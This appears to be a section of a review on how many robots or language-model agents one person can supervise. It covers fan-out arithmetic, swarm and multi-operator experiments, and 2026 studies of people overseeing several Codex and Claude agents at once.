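An operator who can quickly check on four vehicles could spend all their time checking on forty. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, is a rough estimate of the limit.

### Fan-out and waiting

The estimate depends on two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is an agent's neglect tolerance, or how long it can work acceptably well alone. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person then needs to get it working well enough to leave it again. Each agent goes through a cycle of length *NT* + *IT* and needs the person for *IT* of it, so one person has time for

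fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = 1 + *NT* / *IT*

agents. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, attribute this model to Olsen. They cite systems that range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

Suppose each language-model agent on the county's damage report works for 12 minutes, then stops until the duty officer has spent three minutes checking its work. Fan-out is 1 + 12/3 = 5 agents. It rises to nine if the agents can work alone for 24 minutes or the officer can check their work in 90 seconds. It drops from five to four if the officer needs an extra minute per check to recall what the agent was doing.

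These figures assume that the agents stop one after another at exactly the right moments. If both times instead vary at random around the same averages, as in the earlier queue example, the results are:

| Agents | Mean wait for the officer | Share of time each agent works | Agents working on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 80% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 min 23 s | 73% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3 min 44 s | 64% | 3.2 |
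| 7 | 7 min 24 s | 54% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 15 min 10 s | 40% | 4.0 |

Every four minutes of agent work require one minute of the officer's time, so the average number of agents working can't exceed four, however large the team is. With perfect timing, four of the five agents would be working at any moment, but with random timing the average is 3.2. To keep every agent working at least 70% of the time, the officer can have a team of at most three.

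Adding a fifth agent doesn't cause a sudden drop in performance. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, cite experiments in which performance per robot also declined smoothly as the team grew, even at the fan-out limit. They suggest that an operator with time to spare may give a robot more attention than it needs, and a busy one may leave it alone for longer than usual. Fan-out therefore depends on how much poor performance the operator will tolerate. An officer who accepts more mistakes can supervise more agents, but the damage report may be worse.

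### How effort grows with the team

Sycara and Lewis classify human input by how the effort grows with the number of robots, in the notation computer scientists use for algorithms. Effort is constant, or O(1), when one action, such as drawing a search area on a map, directs any number of robots. It is proportional to the number of robots, or O(n), when each one needs its own instruction or approval. It grows faster than the number of robots, or O(>n), when the robots depend on each other and the operator has to coordinate them. For example, if two robots are pushing a box, an operator who corrects one corner then has to attend to the other robot, and then to the first again.

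Some invented times show how much this matters:

| Task for the duty officer | Time required | 4 drones | 40 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw one search area | 1 minute in total | 1 min | 1 min |
| Set each drone's route | 30 seconds per drone | 2 min | 20 min |
| Check each pair of routes for conflicts | 10 seconds per pair | 1 min | 2 h 10 min |

Four drones form six pairs, but forty form 780. With four drones, the officer could do all three tasks in four minutes, and setting each route individually might well give the best plan. With forty, the plan would be out of date before the officer finished checking it.

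The fan-out formula applies only when effort is proportional to team size. If the agents depend on each other, each new agent can also lengthen the interactions with the existing agents, so a fan-out measured in a small team will be too high for a large one.

Team-level input avoids this growth only if the agents can coordinate by themselves. According to Sycara and Lewis, systems that assign roles within a team need so much communication that they become too slow as the team gets large. Swarms scale better, but their designers fix most of the behaviour in advance, which leaves the operator few ways to change it.

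A single instruction can also create later work for the human in proportion to the number of agents. If forty drones search the area the officer drew and each sends back two pictures to confirm, reviewing all 80 at 15 seconds each takes the officer 20 minutes.

### Individual and team-level management with three robots

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes four experiments with 80 people in total. It distinguishes individual management, in which the operator attends to one robot at a time and neglects the others, from team-level management, in which a group of robots carries out a shared instruction.

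In one experiment, sixteen people guided a single robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They took significantly longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it could follow a series of waypoints by itself than when they steered it by hand. An alarm removed the difference. A longer neglect time can therefore increase the wait for help if the robot doesn't alert the operator.

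In another experiment, 23 people directed three simulated robots towards goals that kept appearing in new places. The researchers predicted each team's performance by assuming that people would attend to the robots in turn. In the most complex environment, people who had to steer at least two of the robots by hand did better than predicted because they switched to spreading the robots out, sending each one to nearby goals, and ignoring goals far from any robot. Goodrich and colleagues call this "zone defense". The operators had in effect begun to manage the robots as a group, although the number of robots had not changed. A larger team might cause the same shift, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

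A third experiment tested neglect more directly. Eleven people used three robots to catch three opponents, and two robots had to be near an opponent at the same time to tag it. At random intervals, a game of Tetris interrupted the operator, who could not see or command the robots while it lasted. In one version, the operator commanded individual robots, which could also wander, follow opponents and free themselves when stuck. Another version added a command that moved the whole team to a chosen point.

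With the team command available, the robots made fewer sonar contacts with opponents while the operator was attending to them, but many more while the operator was playing Tetris. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that people spent more of their attention on planning, and that their plans held up better while the robots were neglected. The robots' behavior after a team move also mattered. When they simply stopped, very few people used the command, and those who did got poor results when they looked away. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 11 participants and some never used the team command.

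In the last experiment, 30 people planned how three robots should cross dangerous ground and arrive at set times. They could either change one robot's path and have the software adjust the others, or use displays that showed only arrival times, risks or both. Changing paths took more mouse clicks, led to higher workload scores (NASA-TLX) and produced significantly riskier plans. It was faster only when parts of the map were off limits. For this task, people did better when they managed the team's overall risk and timing, even with three robots. But the software had complete information about the risks. An operator who knew of an unmapped danger would need to see the paths, and Goodrich and colleagues recommend keeping every type of display available.

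### Directing 50 to 200 robots

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of directing parts of a much larger team. In five-minute missions, 32 participants guided simulated swarms of robots. Objects appeared at random places, and the robots had to get close enough to collect information from them before it decayed.

One group of participants used selection, which meant drawing a box around some robots and giving them a behaviour, such as moving to a point or spreading out. The other group placed beacons on the map. Any robot that came within range of a beacon adopted its behaviour until the operator moved or removed the beacon.

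On two maps with obstacles, the number of robots varied from 50 to 200. The researchers gave each robot in a larger swarm weaker sensors and a shorter communication range, so that the swarm's total capability stayed about the same. The swarms collected these average shares of the available information:

| Robots | Selection | Beacons | Random wandering | Cooperative algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
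| 50 | 37% | 39% | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 36% | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| 150 | 28% | 26% | 32% | 49% |
| 200 | 31% | 27% | 32% | 51% |

The last two columns are for swarms without an operator. Random wandering is what the robots would do if an operator took no action after the start. With the cooperative algorithm, they spread out, approached any object they detected and called their neighbours to help.

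Neither autonomous method's performance changed significantly as the swarm grew, so the decline under human control probably comes from the difficulty of instructing more robots. With 150 or 200 robots, people scored slightly below a swarm that nobody directed.

Kolling and colleagues' results show more clearly that selection outperforms beacons at a fixed number of robots than that it scales better. Across all missions with 100 robots, selection averaged 779 points and beacons 627, a significant difference. The researchers also conclude that selection scales better. In their regressions, each additional robot lowered the score by 0.81 points with selection and 1.47 with beacons. But the published statistics imply that a difference this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time if the two methods scaled equally well, and the researchers' combined analysis found no significant interaction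 between the method and the number of robots.

With larger swarms, people directed more robots with each instruction instead of giving more instructions, so their effort stayed roughly constant while their control became less precise. When they used selection, the correlation between the number of instructions and the score was 0.11 with 50 robots and 0.79 with 200. This suggests that some people could have done better with the large swarms by putting in more effort, although the more active operators may simply have been more skilled.

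The operator's experience may also matter more than the number of robots. In a single mission with 200 robots, one operator who had helped design the interface collected 48% of the information, well above the novices' average with 50 robots.

On an open map with 100 robots, people collected 49% with selection and 38% with beacons, while random wandering collected 64% and the cooperative algorithm 75%. Obstacles reduced the amount collected by random wandering more than the amount collected by people using selection. On a map with corridors and rooms, selection collected 35% and random wandering 29%, but the cooperative algorithm again collected the most, at 40%.

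This comparison favours the cooperative algorithm, because its designers knew exactly what the task would be and the software recognised every object. Random wandering had no such advantage but still beat human control in the open. Kolling and colleagues estimate that an operator using beacons would need about 225 actions in five minutes to copy what a simpler algorithm did automatically.

### When agents join or leave

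Those swarms stayed the same size throughout a mission, but real teams lose agents and gain replacements. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. The 34 participants saw seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

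In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second study, 18 other people watched clips of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared each rating with ratings of the same number of drones when the previous clip also showed that number.

People generally rated their workload as equal to this baseline or lower after a small increase, and as equal or higher after a small decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases ease people in, and that some of the earlier load lingers after a small decrease. Neither effect on workload appeared after changes of eight or more drones, which they attribute to a mental reset. However, accuracy fell when eight drones joined and rose when eight left.

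The ratings may have a simpler explanation than lingering strain. A person who has just rated 14 drones as a 4 may also rate 16 drones as a 4 because the two clips look alike. This would make ratings too low after small increases and too high after small decreases. A change of eight drones is obvious enough to prompt a fresh judgement. Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest, and compared averages without reporting significance tests.

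They recommend adding drones in small steps and removing them in larger ones where possible. A planner might also hold back routine requests just after many agents have joined, when people are more likely to miss something. But the participants only had to watch the drones, and software could detect a missing one by itself. The study did not test how changes in team size affect people who also assign tasks or answer questions.

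### Adding people

If one person can't keep up, a second can take over some of the agents. In the fan-out example, when ten agents share one officer, an average of 4.0 are working. With two officers handling five agents each, an average of 6.4 in total would be working, provided the agents have enough to do and the officers don't need to consult each other.

Whetten and colleagues tested this with 48 people, 16 of whom worked alone and 32 in pairs. They searched a simulated area for explosives. Some had six robots that helped to find bombs inside buildings, and others also had eight that swept for mines outdoors. These are the averages for the first 20 minutes:

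| Result | One person | Two people together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombs found, with 6 robots | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use, with 6 robots | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found, with 14 robots | 28.0 | 30.5 |

A second person raised the number of bombs found by 42% but the number of mines by only 9%. Whetten and colleagues attribute the limited gain to two effects. The first, task saturation, is that with only six robots and five buildings, putting more robots to work did little to speed up the search for bombs. The second, task diffusion, is that most of the mines lay near building entrances, and once people had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and less important.

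Adding a second person did ease the workload. In the version with 14 robots, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure. A second operator may therefore be worth adding to free up attention, even if the agents accomplish little more.

In many pairs, one person concentrated on the mines. The member who found more averaged 26.1 mines, and the other averaged 4.4. Whetten and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between specialisation and mines found, and they describe specialisation as a key element of good performance. But they measured specialisation as the difference between the numbers of mine-sweeping robots the two people used. If one person used none, this difference equals the total number of mine-sweepers in use, so the correlation may only show that pairs using more mine-sweepers found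 more mines.

They also compared two operators with five robots each to one operator with ten in simulation. The two operators did better, even after a 20% deduction for time spent communicating. However, the simulation's settings made extra attention unusually valuable, because an operator working at full capacity would leave each robot when it had reached only a tenth of its maximum performance.

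People whose decisions affect each other also need a way to agree. Grosh and Goodrich (2020), in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, compared a hierarchy with a flat team using simulated robots and people. Four operators, each with their own swarm, had to choose different sites from a set of eight. In the hierarchy, they reported to a leader, who assigned the sites. In the flat team, each operator claimed the best free site they knew of and told the others, and the earlier claim won any conflict.

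The researchers varied how long a message took to arrive and how long operators had to wait between messages. If sending was otherwise easy, the hierarchy almost always found the best assignment as long as a message took no more than 45% of the time available for coordination. A report has to reach the leader and an order has to come back, so if each message takes 55% of that time, the order arrives too late.

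The flat team's results worsened more gradually, but over a wide range of conditions it found the best assignment in at most 30% to 40% of runs. When communication was poor, it did slightly better than the hierarchy or about the same. The paper's summary is more favourable to flat teams than these results justify, and most differences at particular settings were not significant. Real operators might also find ways around a slow leader that the simulated ones could not.

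### People who supervise several language-model agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many agents people run at once in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other office work. The study counted agents as running at once if their work in separate threads overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

In the week before 11 June 2026, 64% of individual Codex users and 67% of users in organisations other than OpenAI never ran more than one agent at once. At OpenAI, only 11% of users stayed at one agent, and 29% ran five or more at the same time at some point. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had agents running for a total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, compared with 2.5 hours for the median employee. The number of Codex users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year, so these figures may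 already be out of date.

Johnston and colleagues describe the OpenAI employees as overseeing a team of agents. Their data show that the agents run at the same time, but not what the person does meanwhile. Each thread is largely independent, with its own instructions and questions, so supervising five agents may take five times as much work as supervising one. The study did not measure approvals or interruptions, so it can't show whether people stop approving individual steps as they run more agents. Long running times are weak evidence that they do, because the measure includes pauses of up to 30 minutes.

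Anthropic provides clearer evidence of a change in people's work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Reading time is proportional to the amount written, so if the agents wrote twice as much, reading it all would take the whole week.

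Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by monitoring groups of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". The share of such work rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Wang and colleagues cite the same study as an example of people building tools to sort competing requests from agents.

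The Korean summary also reports that agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for human input, which is a different quantity. Hochstein (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, describes the agents as waiting longer than they work, which fits the Korean summary's version.

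In the fan-out example, agents would be stopped 80% of the time only if 20 of them shared one officer. In a real workplace, even a single agent can be stopped for that share of the time if the employee overseeing it is in a long meeting. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

Some of the input that people give to language-model agents already takes the same effort no matter how many agents use it. Codex users can save instructions for a type of work as a "skill", which any number of agents can then reuse. The share of active users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5% in early March to 27% in June, and at OpenAI it was 96%. These figures include ready-made skills, such as image generation, so they overstate how many people write lasting instructions of their own.

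The effect of running more agents is hard to separate from the effect of experience. OpenAI's employees know the models well, share advice and have no usage limits, and any of these could change how they supervise. The models have also improved, so someone who approves fewer steps than six months ago may have more agents, more skill or better agents. A fair test would give both new and experienced users two agents in some weeks and eight in others, with the same model and similar tasks, and count approvals, interruptions and missed errors. If new users approved fewer steps with eight agents than with two, experience could not be the whole explanation.

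### Which changes of style have been tested

Only one experiment with people in this section, by Kolling and colleagues, compared two forms of input at several team sizes. Operators directed groups of robots in both forms, and the smallest swarm had 50 robots, so the experiment can't show when an operator should stop directing agents individually. Goodrich and colleagues compared individual and team-level management, but never with more than three robots. Hunt and colleagues varied the number of drones but didn't let anyone direct them. The simulation of robots dismantling nuclear facilities, described earlier, varied both team size and the operator's role, but assumed the effects of the operator's involvement.

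The usual advice to move from individual assignments to team-level goals as a team grows is thus mostly an inference. It is safe for very large teams, because nobody can give forty drones individual attention every few minutes. For teams of about five to twenty agents, a size many people now use with language models, the best point to switch could depend less on the number of agents than on how long each can work alone and how much they depend on each other. An experiment could settle this by giving the same people individual and team-level control of 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents, with enough work to keep every agent busy.
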